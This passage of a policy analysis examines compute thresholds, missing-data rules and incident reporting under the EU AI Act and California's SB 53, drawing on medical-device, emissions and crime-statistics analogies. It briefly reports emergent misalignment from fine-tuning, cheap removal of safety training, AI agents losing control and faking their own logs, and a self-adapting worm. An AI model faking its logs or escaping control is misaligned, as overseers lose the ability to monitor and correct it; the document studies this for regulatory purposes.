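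The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. If a company fine-tunes every parameter of a dense model, the parameter count cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold depends on the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so a company modifying it this way would have to train on more than a third of that, or 5.2 trillion tokens, to cross the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach it.

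If a company can neither know nor estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use fixed thresholds instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and a company uses 5 × 10^24 to modify it. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is 10^25 and it isn't a provider. If it doesn't know, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

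| Original model | A third of its actual compute | Fallback line | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3 × 10^25, systemic risk | 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times stricter |
| 3.3 × 10^24, no systemic risk (the estimate for DeepSeek-V3) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 33 times stricter |
| 6 × 10^24, designated by the Commission as having systemic risk | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | More lenient |

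A strict fallback is sensible, since a lenient one would reward companies for not asking how much compute the original model used. But a company may ask and get no answer. The European Commission's published answers to providers list computing resources among the facts that a provider must document for the authorities, but not among those it must give to companies building on its model. The AI Office could solve this without revealing the figure by telling a modifier only whether it is above or below the threshold.

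Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to become its new provider has to document only their own changes and the data they added. The new provider of a model with systemic risk has the full set of duties for that class.

### Why the original provider is treated differently

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the one-third threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. The original provider's later versions remain the same model, even if a contractor does the work. The Commission's reason is that developers compress models, merge their weights and train them on each other's output, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The original provider also has duties throughout the model's life, whereas another company has none until something triggers them.

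By contrast, under the earlier draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), a provider's own modification could create a distinct model, with its own documentation and risk assessment. For models with systemic risk, the threshold was about 3 × 10^24 operations, whatever the size of the original.

The final version saves paperwork and prevents a provider from escaping its duties by calling an update small. But the AI Office may end up with one file for a product that no longer resembles the original, and no fixed point at which the provider must compare the latest version with the first.

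It isn't always obvious who made a change. A customer who fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's API supplies the examples, but OpenAI runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

### Two different totals in SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) measures a model differently from its developer. A model's total includes the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on a frontier model.

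A firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore isn't a frontier developer, even though it has a frontier model, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about a critical safety incident. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the law doesn't settle whether that includes a copy modified by another company. If the modified copy escaped control and killed someone, the state might not receive a report from either company.

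A lawyer for the state could reply that the definition of a developer refers to the same technical specifications as the definition of a model, and that these add the original run to later training. The firm's total would then include both. This reading is strained because the definition of a developer is based on what the person has used. It would also make every small business that adapts a large open model a frontier developer, which is the kind of burden the legislature wanted to avoid.

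The table compares the two regimes, assuming that the second company has no other large models.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds 10^25 operations to its own model of 2 × 10^26 | Same model, same provider | Frontier developer; new transparency report if the change is substantial |
| Another company adds 10^22 to that model | Not a provider | Frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer |
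| Another company adds 8 × 10^25 to it | Provider of a new model with systemic risk | Frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer |
| A company adds 2 × 10^25 to someone else's model of 9 × 10^25 | Not a provider | Frontier model with no frontier developer at all |

In the last case, neither company used 10^26 operations on its own, but together they did. A single company that did the same work would have to report. California could close this gap by giving the duties to whoever makes the change that takes a model over the threshold.

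### Small changes by several companies

A rule that applies to each modification separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose a model starts at 3 × 10^24 operations and passes through five companies, each of which adds 30 percent to the total it receives. The final model has about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's upper threshold. If each company compares its work with the model it received, each has added less than a third, so nobody has to notify the Commission.

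The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the one a company received or the first in the chain. If it means the first, the second company would already exceed the one-third threshold, since it adds about 1.2 × 10^24 operations and a third of the starting model's compute is 10^24. Even under that reading, a single modification can move a model into the upper class unnoticed. A company that adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 stays under a third but brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25.

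Under the AI Office's draft, a modifier would have become a provider with systemic-risk duties if its own compute and the original model's together passed 10^25 FLOP, and if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original's compute. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, welcomed this test because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing development among themselves. The final rules for modifiers omit the test. A provider must still count the compute used to train any weights it builds on, but a company below the one-third threshold is not a provider. For the duties to apply, the Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

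Comparing behaviour instead of compute would not solve the problem unless the baseline stayed fixed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose scoring a model on several broad capabilities before and after a change. The distance between the two versions is the sum of the differences:

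d = |O₁ − M₁| + |O₂ − M₂| + … + |Oₙ − Mₙ|

Here O₁ is the original's score on the first capability and M₁ is the modified model's score on it. Suppose a model counts as new at a distance of 1, and three successive updates each raise the score on a different capability by 0.4. Each update is only 0.4 from the version before it and counts as minor, but the last version is 1.2 from the original and counts as new. If the distance were only the largest difference on any one capability, the last version would still be 0.4 from the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it adds up over successive changes, as long as later ones don't reverse earlier ones. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

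### Large changes from little compute

Compute is also a weak measure of how much a modification matters. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200 per model. Neither modification would require anywhere near a third of the compute used to train the original model.

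Pacchiardi and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch, because removing knowledge or skills from a model is much easier than adding them, and some fine-tuning methods change behaviour with far less compute than others. They conclude that regulators would need experiments on each common method before relying on compute to predict a change in behaviour. Their own capability scores can also miss changes in behaviour, because a model can keep the same abilities and become more inclined to misuse them. They suggest adding measures of such tendencies but leave that to future work.

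Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short structured check of what could go wrong and how badly. A company that modified a model would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major new risk. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would normally pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan could also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a database of sensitive nuclear documents.

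The scan would catch cases that a compute measure misses, but it relies on the judgement of a company that takes on duties if it finds a problem. Small firms may also lack the expertise. A simpler option for incident reporting is to require any company that modifies and supplies a covered model to report serious harm, however small its modification. A firm whose product never harms anyone would then have almost nothing to do, and the authority would not have to decide in advance which changes were dangerous.

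### Chains of medical devices

American medical-device law shows how comparisons can form a long chain when each new product only has to resemble an earlier one. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences don't raise new kinds of safety question and the evidence shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most applications include no clinical trial. The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, and the chain can go back to products sold before the system began in 1976.

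Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The FDA had cleared the implant, DePuy's ASR XL, without a clinical trial. Its ancestry included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after a British registry found that about 13 percent of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. Roughly 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant.

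One case isn't enough to establish how often such chains go wrong, and many devices cleared this way have worked well. But small permitted increases compound under any rule that compares each version only with the last. If each version may exceed the last by 5 percent, the tenth successor can exceed the original by 63 percent without any step breaking the rule.

The FDA is more careful when a manufacturer changes its own device. Its guidance tells the manufacturer to compare the changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, not the last version sold. Small changes therefore add up until they require a new application. An AI law could identify substantial modifications the same way, by comparing each update with the last version that had a full report. SB 53 doesn't specify which version to use, so a developer could make ten modest updates, compare each with the one before,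 and never publish a new transparency report.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's Code of Practice uses a reference model as its form of predicate. Signatories normally send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update, and don't have to bring in independent evaluators, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk they have identified.

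The model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause systemic harm compared with the reference model. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the company must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment and report, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

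This is safer than the 510(k) route in one respect. Each model must score no higher than its reference, so a long chain of models can't drift far upwards in measured capability. The benchmarks are the weak point, since a lightweight test may miss the kind of change that Betley and colleagues found. Accepting models from before July 2025 also resembles accepting devices from before 1976, because some of those models never had the kind of assessment the Code now requires.

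The concession is still reasonable for reporting. A smaller, weaker version of a model the AI Office already knows about would add little to the Office's files, and the company must still report serious incidents involving the smaller version.

### Baselines built on poor records

Even a well-designed comparison can fail if the original figure is wrong. The EU's emissions trading system began in 2005 and required power stations and large factories to hold one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Governments gave away nearly all the allowances, mostly based on past emissions. Few governments had reliable records for individual plants, so they relied on unverified figures that companies had supplied quickly. A company that reported higher past emissions could expect more allowances.

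The first verified figures came out in April and May 2006 and showed a surplus of allowances. The price fell from about €30 in April to less than half that by mid-May. By the end of 2007, first-phase allowances were almost worthless, partly because companies couldn't save them for the next phase.

Denny Ellerman and Barbara Buchner examined the surplus in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (2008). Emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 percent below the number of allowances. They warned that this didn't prove the baselines had been too high, because companies might have cut their emissions. They tentatively estimated these cuts at 50 to 100 million tonnes a year, enough to account for much of the surplus, but also concluded that governments had handed out too many allowances. Without reliable earlier data, nobody could separate the two effects precisely.

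A company that modifies an AI model has a similar interest in a high baseline, because the one-third threshold rises with the original model's compute. The Commission's 30 percent margin of error already makes that threshold uncertain. If a provider reports 3 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25, which puts the threshold between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. A modification of 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be above or below it.

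The Commission used verified 2005 emissions figures to cut by about 10 percent the totals that governments had proposed for the second phase of emissions trading (2008 to 2012). The AI Office could likewise treat the first compute figures it receives as provisional, check those that other companies use as baselines, and recalculate the threshold when it gets a better figure.

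## Filling gaps in missing and old data

The AI Office can correct a provisional compute figure only if somebody has a better one. For some older models, nobody will have one, because the developers trained them before any law required developers to keep records. A reporting law therefore needs a rule for missing data, and the right rule depends on why the data is missing.

### Never recorded, held elsewhere or withheld

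Sometimes the compute was never recorded. For example, a company may have generated synthetic text in 2023, discarded most of it and kept no log of the chips it used. The compute used to generate the discarded text counts toward the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the company can't look up how much that was.

In other cases, someone else has the missing compute figure. A company that rented its chips may have lost its own logs while the cloud provider still has the bills. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record each customer's chip types, chip-hours and power draw for commercial reasons. Each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they are incomplete if the company also used its own chips or a second provider. Electricity records can also be used to estimate compute roughly. They don't show whether the power went to AI training or, say, climate simulation, but that matters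 less when the company admits it trained the model at that site and only the amount of compute is in doubt.

A bill for computing time can be enough to show whether training crossed a legal threshold, even if the company has no record of how busy the chips were. Suppose the bill shows 10 million hours on H100 chips. If they ran at 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed, training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so even the low estimate is above the EU threshold of 10^25. With 6 million hours, the range would be 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25, and the bill alone would not show whether training crossed the threshold.

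Finally, a developer may have the figure and refuse to give it. Many leading companies withhold their training compute from the public, although the European Commission may have it on file. A company that would rather not disclose a figure also has a reason to claim to have lost it. Any leniency for lost records should therefore require the company to describe where it looked and whom it asked.

### Four ways to respond

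When a company lacks required data, a regulator can accept its best estimate, accept an explanation for the gap, prescribe a substitute value, or assume the worst case. Each response gives the company a different reason to keep good records.

| Response | Example | Reason to keep better records |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a best estimate | EU guidelines on training compute | Weak, unless somebody checks the estimate |
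| Accept an explained absence | EU rules on training data for older models | Weak, but readers can see what is missing |
| Prescribe a substitute | Short monitor failures at American power plants | Moderate, because the company can't choose the value |
| Assume the worst | Long failures at badly monitored power plants | Strong, if a high figure costs the company something |

Under American tax law, people who withhold information can be taxed on an estimate close to the worst case. If a taxpayer doesn't file a return, the Internal Revenue Service can prepare one from what employers and banks have reported, usually without the deductions the taxpayer could have claimed. The taxpayer can still reduce the bill by filing a proper return. This is fair because the taxpayer can correct the high estimate, but it would be much less fair to someone whose records burned in a fire.

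### What the EU forgives in older models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of models from before August 2025 do not have to retrain them or carry out unlearning if neither is possible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must explain such cases in their copyright policy and in the public summary of training content.

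That passage conflates whether a company must change the model with whether it must supply the missing information. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is clearer about the second question. A provider that cannot supply some information "despite best efforts" may leave it out of the summary, but must state and justify the gap there. The provider must therefore try to find the information before leaving it out.

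This leniency is reasonable. The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Providers must list, among other things, the web domains from which they took the most content. A company that collected web pages in 2022 and kept only the text had no reason to save such a list.

The relief doesn't cover a provider that trained a model in early 2025 and released it that September, although that provider may lack the same information for the same reason. The guidelines only advise such a provider to tell the AI Office how and when it will comply.

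The relief also doesn't extend to compute. The technical documentation for an old model must still include its training compute by the August 2027 deadline, and the ordinary 30 percent margin applies. The guidelines don't explain what a provider should do if its surviving records can't support an estimate that precise. If a provider doesn't know how much energy a model consumed, the AI Act lets it work that out from the compute, but this doesn't help when the compute is unknown.

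Disclosed gaps can help the Commission decide which records to insist on for future models, for example if 30 of the first 50 summaries had the same gap. But providers judge first what counts as a disproportionate burden, so the Commission will need to question some of their claims. It can request information from providers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use the same powers against a provider that has the information but won't hand it over.

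### Estimating compute from outside

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, outsiders can sometimes estimate it. Epoch AI, which keeps the largest public collection of such estimates, uses roughly three methods. If the number of parameters and training tokens is known, it applies the standard formula. Otherwise it looks for statements about the chips and the length of the training run, as it did for Grok-3, because xAI had talked publicly about its cluster. If it has neither kind of information, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Its estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra relied partly on such comparisons.

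Epoch AI expects 90 percent of the estimates it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, rising to a factor of 10 for "likely" estimates and 30 for "speculative" ones. The Commission's 30 percent margin is far narrower than any of these ranges.

A rough estimate can still be enough to determine whether a company should have filed. If the estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is within a factor of 3, the true figure is between 2.2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. OpenAI would have to notify the Commission anywhere in that range, but the estimate would be too rough to determine whether GPT-5 counts as a frontier model in California. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 10, the range would also extend below the EU threshold.

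Analysts who estimate training compute by comparing benchmark scores assume that models with similar scores took similar compute to train. An analyst who relied on GPT-5's scores alone would have overestimated its training compute, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 but probably used less.

Fewer outside estimates are also available now. No published estimate for the leading closed models released in 2026 appears firm enough to apply a threshold, because their developers disclose neither model size nor the length of training runs. Outside estimates were most useful when companies still published some of these inputs. A regulator that relies on them to expose false declarations may find them weakest for the models it most wants to check.

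### Substitute data at power plants

The American acid-rain programme does not let companies choose the values that replace missing data. Power plants covered by the programme measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour, and their owners need an allowance for every ton the plants emit. When a monitor fails, the owner must fill in each missing hour using the federal regulation *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR).

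The steps for filling a gap depend on how long it lasts and on the monitor's past reliability. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* measures that reliability as "monitor data availability", the percentage of the unit's last 8,760 operating hours (the number of hours in a year) that have valid readings.

An invented plant shows how the steps affect the reported total. It runs for 8,000 hours a year and emits an average of 2 tons of sulphur dioxide an hour, so its true total is 16,000 tons. The usual concentration in its chimney is 400 parts per million (ppm). In the 720 valid hours before each gap, 90 percent of readings were at or below 480 ppm, 95 percent at or below 520 ppm, and the highest was 600 ppm. The maximum potential concentration, a worst-case value that depends mainly on the fuel, is 1,000 ppm. For simplicity, availability stays constant all year and the gas flow monitor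 never fails.

| Availability | Length of gaps | Substitute value | Missing hours | Reported tons |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 98% | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after: 400 ppm | 160 | 16,000 |
| 96% | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile: 480 ppm | 320 | 16,128 |
| 92% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile: 520 ppm | 640 | 16,384 |
| 85% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours: 600 ppm | 1,200 | 17,200 |
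| 75% | Any | Maximum potential concentration: 1,000 ppm | 2,000 | 22,000 |

The plant emits the same amount in every row, but its reported total rises by 37.5 percent as its monitoring gets worse, because there are more missing hours and each one adds more to the total. A missing hour adds 0.4 tons in the second row and 3 tons in the last.

At $200 per allowance, roughly the price in 1999, the owner in the last row would pay $1.2 million a year for 6,000 tons of pollution that never happened, which would easily justify repairing the monitor. Since 2012, allowances have generally sold for less than $1, so the same 6,000 tons would cost under $6,000. Overstating missing data therefore encourages owners to keep good records only if a high figure is expensive for them.

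The regulation lets an owner avoid the high values. Readings from a certified backup monitor count as valid, so no substitution is necessary. An owner who can prove that the plant's pollution controls were working during the gap may use a lower substitute. For oxygen, the owner must use low percentiles instead of high ones, because a low oxygen reading usually leads to a higher calculated emission.

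The generous treatment of short gaps makes some cheating possible. If the invented plant's owner burned dirtier coal for a day, emitted 900 ppm and switched off the monitor, the owner would report the usual 400 ppm for those 24 hours and hide 60 tons. Tampering with a monitor is a crime, and each day of it also lowers the monitor's availability. Starting from 98 percent, the owner could do this about 11 times before availability fell below 95 percent and the rules became stricter.

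### Neutral estimates for greenhouse gases

In the American greenhouse-gas reporting programme, poor records generally don't lead to higher substitute values for missing data. If a measurement of the fuel's carbon content is missing, for example, the company uses the average of the valid values before and after the gap, according to eCFR. If the later value isn't available when the report is due, the company can use the earlier one or its best available estimate. However, some units that already monitor under the acid-rain rules use those rules' substitutes instead.

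If the invented plant could fill its gaps this way, it would report about 16,000 tons in every row. This method is better for a national inventory because its estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low, whereas adding up penalty values from hundreds of plants would exaggerate the country's emissions. However, it gives the owner little reason to fix the monitor. Penalty values therefore suit the programme in which companies have to buy allowances, while this method suits the one in which they only submit information.

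When the greenhouse-gas programme began on 1 January 2010, many factories had not yet installed the required meters, so until 31 March it also let them use "best available monitoring methods", such as existing meters, suppliers' data or engineering calculations. The EPA could extend this permission for factories that needed longer, but generally not beyond the end of 2010. *Q85. Is the use of Subpart C tiers required after 2010*, a help page for reporting companies, lists exceptions for hydrogen plants, petrochemical plants and refineries. When the EPA later added importers and exporters of certain equipment, it gave them a similar allowance, with the first deadline moved to 30 June 2011, according to J. J. Keller's copy of the rule.

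This is a useful model for AI laws because the leniency was temporary. In the first three months, companies could report without perfect equipment, but they knew the ordinary standard would soon apply. The EU's relief for missing training data applies only to older models, but it has no end date, so the gaps for those models can remain permanently.

The programme's future is uncertain. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed ending the reporting duty for most types of source. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) then moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and in October EPA (2026) moved it again, to 10 March 2027.

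At the beginning of November 2026, the repeal was still a proposal. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements* reports that the EPA was considering more than 50,000 comments on it and did not have its online reporting tool ready in time. On 22 October, two environmental groups sued over the latest delay. Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025. Colorado's programme had relied on the federal tool, so the state made its own forms to let companies keep reporting.

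More than 8,000 facilities are waiting to learn whether they must report. Those that keep measuring can submit their data late, but if some stop because they expect a repeal, nobody will be able to recreate the missing measurements if a court or a later government restores the duty. An AI authority that postpones a reporting deadline should therefore tell companies to keep the records anyway.

### Why a missing incident report is harder to fill

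Substituting estimates for missing readings works for chimney emissions because they are similar from one hour to the next. If a plant emitted 400 ppm at two o'clock and at four, 400 ppm is a sensible guess for three. But an AI agent's good behavior on Monday and Wednesday is very little evidence about what it did on Tuesday.

Filling the gap with an average would be no better. If a company has two reportable incidents a year, an authority could enter 0.04 for a week without records. But it still wouldn't know which model was involved, what went wrong or whether other companies had the same weakness, which is the information it requires reports to get. Assuming the worst would be absurd, because the authority would have to record a catastrophe whenever a log was missing.

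Estimates can help show how many incidents happened across a whole country or industry, but they need enough reports from similar organisations. The FBI learned in 2021 how much estimates depend on those reports.

### The FBI's missing year

For decades most American police agencies sent the FBI monthly crime totals that counted only the most serious offence in each incident. A newer system records every offence and the details of each incident. The FBI stopped accepting the old format on 1 January 2021, after giving about five years' notice.

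Many agencies were not ready for the new format. About 63 percent sent data for 2021, down from about 85 percent the year before. The agencies that sent data served roughly 65 percent of the population, compared with the usual share of around 95 percent. The police departments of New York City and Los Angeles sent no data in the new format, and very few agencies in California and Florida sent any.

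The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics then estimated the national totals. They gave extra weight to agencies that had reported, to represent similar agencies that hadn't, and filled in missing months for agencies that had reported for only part of the year. They estimated 22,900 murders in 2021, with a 95 percent interval of 21,300 to 24,600. The estimate for 2020 was 22,000. Murders had apparently risen by about 4 percent, but the interval was wide enough to include a fall.

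The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got a clearer count from death certificates, recording 26,031 homicides in 2021, up 6 percent from 24,576 in 2020. Doctors and coroners fill in death certificates whether or not the local police have installed new software, so this count didn't have the same gap. The CDC's definition of homicide differs somewhat from the FBI's, which partly explains its higher totals.

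The FBI accepted the old format again for 2022, and coverage recovered to about 93 percent of the population. That helped later statistics, but the published interval for 2021 shows that the estimate was still very uncertain even with nearly 12,000 agencies reporting.

An AI authority would collect reports from far fewer organizations than the FBI does. Suppose four of five large developers each report three losses of control and the fifth reports nothing. The FBI's approach would estimate three for the fifth company and 15 for the group. But if the fifth company were like OpenAI, which counted more than 80 during testing, the true total would be over 90. There are too few developers, and they differ too much, to estimate one company's count from the others'. A company may also report nothing because it has had more incidents than the rest.

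### Choosing a method for AI reports

Compute reports can use most of these methods. For training runs that ended before the duty began, the authority should accept a best estimate, based on cloud bills or electricity records if the developer's own logs are gone. The estimate should be a range, which shows the uncertainty better than a single number. Penalties for gaps in these records make little sense, since they can't improve the records of a run that has already ended.

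For new runs, substitutes like those for power plants would work well, because a higher compute figure can bring heavier duties. Suppose a company trains a model for 8 million H100 hours and complete logs show that the chips ran at 33 percent of their peak speed. The total is 9.4 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold. If the logs were missing for half the run, the company might have to fill that half with the highest weekly figure from the surviving logs. If that figure were 42 percent, the total would be 1.07 × 10^25 and the company would have to notify the Commission. If there were no logs, the company might have to assume that the chips ran at peak speed throughout, which gives 2.8 × 10^25. The company could avoid both higher figures by keeping a simple log.

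But a high substitute also makes the rules more lenient for companies that modify the model, because it raises the EU's one-third threshold. In this example, that threshold would be about 3.1 × 10^24 operations with the true total and 9.5 × 10^24 with the highest substitute. Because the original developer lost its logs, other companies could make much larger changes without reporting them. The AI Office would need a high value to decide the original model's class and a low one to judge modifications, just as the power-plant rules reverse the percentiles for oxygen. It should also mark both as substitutes, so nobody mistakes them for measurements when counting models or studying trends.

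If a developer has the figure but refuses to give it, the authority could use the top of an outside estimate's range until the developer supplies something better. This resembles the tax office's approach and has the same justification. It would help little with models that have no credible outside estimate, where the power to demand documents and impose fines matters more.

For incident reports, the authority would do better to make gaps visible than to fill them. In the FBI's newer system, an agency with no crimes in a month can file a "zero report", which distinguishes a quiet month from a failure to report. The authority could likewise require AI developers that know of no reportable incident to declare this each quarter. A developer could still overlook an incident, but to hide one it would have to make a false statement instead of keeping quiet.

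The declaration would mean more if the developer also reported how much it could observe. The authority could adapt the measure used for chimney monitors and ask for the share of agents' running time for which the developer has complete, unaltered logs. A company that reports two incidents with 99 percent coverage may well be safer than one that reports none with 60 percent. The authority shouldn't estimate the total by dividing the number of reported incidents by the coverage, because agents may do the most damage while their logs are missing. At Hugging Face, agents faked parts of their own logs. A large unexplained gap in the logs of an agent with internet access would therefore be worth reporting in itself.

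Other people's records can supply some of what the developer misses, as death certificates did for murder. Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. An authority that also takes reports from victims, cloud providers and hospitals can compare them with developers' reports. It will still miss unreported incidents that nobody outside the company noticed.

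## Checking a threshold for gaps and revising it

An authority's own files can't show what its threshold misses, because nearly everything in them concerns cases above it. To find the gaps, a reviewer needs figures from another source or has to look closely at cases near the threshold.

### Comparing reports with an independent source

The most direct check is to compare the reports with independent measurements. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories report their own releases of listed chemicals, against readings from government air monitors. They found that the readings did not always fall when factories reported large cuts.

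If two lists of incidents overlap, a reviewer can also estimate how many incidents are on neither. The formula, which biologists use to count fish, is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ is the number of incidents on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both and N the estimated total. Suppose AI developers report 40 incidents in a year. Customers, hospitals and journalists find 30, of which 12 are also among the developers' 40. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both.

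The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is probably false for AI incidents, because a company has more reason to report something the press already knows about. That would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so it is safer to treat 42 as a minimum.

AI regulators don't yet have a good second list. Responding to New York's law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it.

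### Sampling just below the line

A reviewer can also examine some of the cases that fell just below the threshold. The AI Office could choose 20 models at random from those whose providers estimated their training compute at between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and ask to see the calculations. If all 20 were correct, the Office could be fairly confident that most of the others were too, but not that all of them were. If 14 percent of the calculations in a large group were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in 20.

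For incidents, the equivalent is a list of events that a developer considered and decided not to report. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control during testing would be a good starting point. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the incident section does not give California's emergency office the power to demand such a list.

The reviewer should also read some reports from just above the threshold. If only one in 100 of these led the authority to act, the threshold could probably rise. It should fall if one in five of the events just below it would have led to action.

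### Measuring a cluster under the line

Some companies may stay below a threshold on purpose. Economists call the resulting cluster "bunching", and Emmanuel Saez showed how to measure it for income tax in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010). The analyst sorts the cases by size into narrow bands and draws a smooth curve through the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many cases would fall near the threshold if it had no effect. The excess is the actual number of cases just below the threshold minus the number expected there.

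In this invented example, providers must notify the authority about models above 10^25 operations. The number of models falls by four from each band to the next, except near the threshold.

| Declared training compute (10^24 operations) | Expected models | Declared models | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–6 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 28 | 30 | +2 |
| 9–10 | 24 | 44 | +20 |
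| 10–11 | 20 | 6 | −14 |
| 11–12 | 16 | 8 | −8 |
| 12–13 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 13–14 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

There are 22 more models than expected just below the threshold and 22 fewer just above it. This suggests that providers kept 22 models under the threshold, or declared that they had. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, because the curve predicts 52 models in the two bands below the threshold, and a count of that size typically varies by chance by about 7 (the square root of 52), roughly a third of the excess.

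A cluster can have innocent causes. Because people like round numbers, a company might budget for slightly under 10^25 operations even if no law mentioned that figure. The analyst can test for this by repeating the calculation at 2 × 10^25, another round number but one where no duty begins.

### French firms and American public companies

The best-known cluster is in France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, uses manufacturing data for 2000 in which roughly 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. It estimates that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

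Philippe Askenazy and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the cluster just below 50 employees came from firms understating their workforce. The drop at 50 was far smaller in payroll records. If firms really stay small to avoid a reporting law's duties, the threshold is distorting the economy, and the legislature might phase the duties in more gradually. If they understate their size, the authority needs better checks.

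In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a rule that companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands must have an auditor examine their internal financial controls. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that companies below the threshold had started behaving as if they wanted to stay there. They invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reported lower earnings than similar companies that had no reason to stay below it.

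Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later measured bunching at this and several other regulatory thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024). They used how far companies went to stay below the thresholds to estimate that the rules together cost a typical public company about 4 percent of its market value.

The $75 million test is easier to manipulate than SB 53's revenue test because it uses the value of the shares on one day each year, while the revenue test covers a whole calendar year. A company could still delay a large contract from December to January, but that would help only if its revenue was already close to $500 million.

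### No such evidence for AI developers

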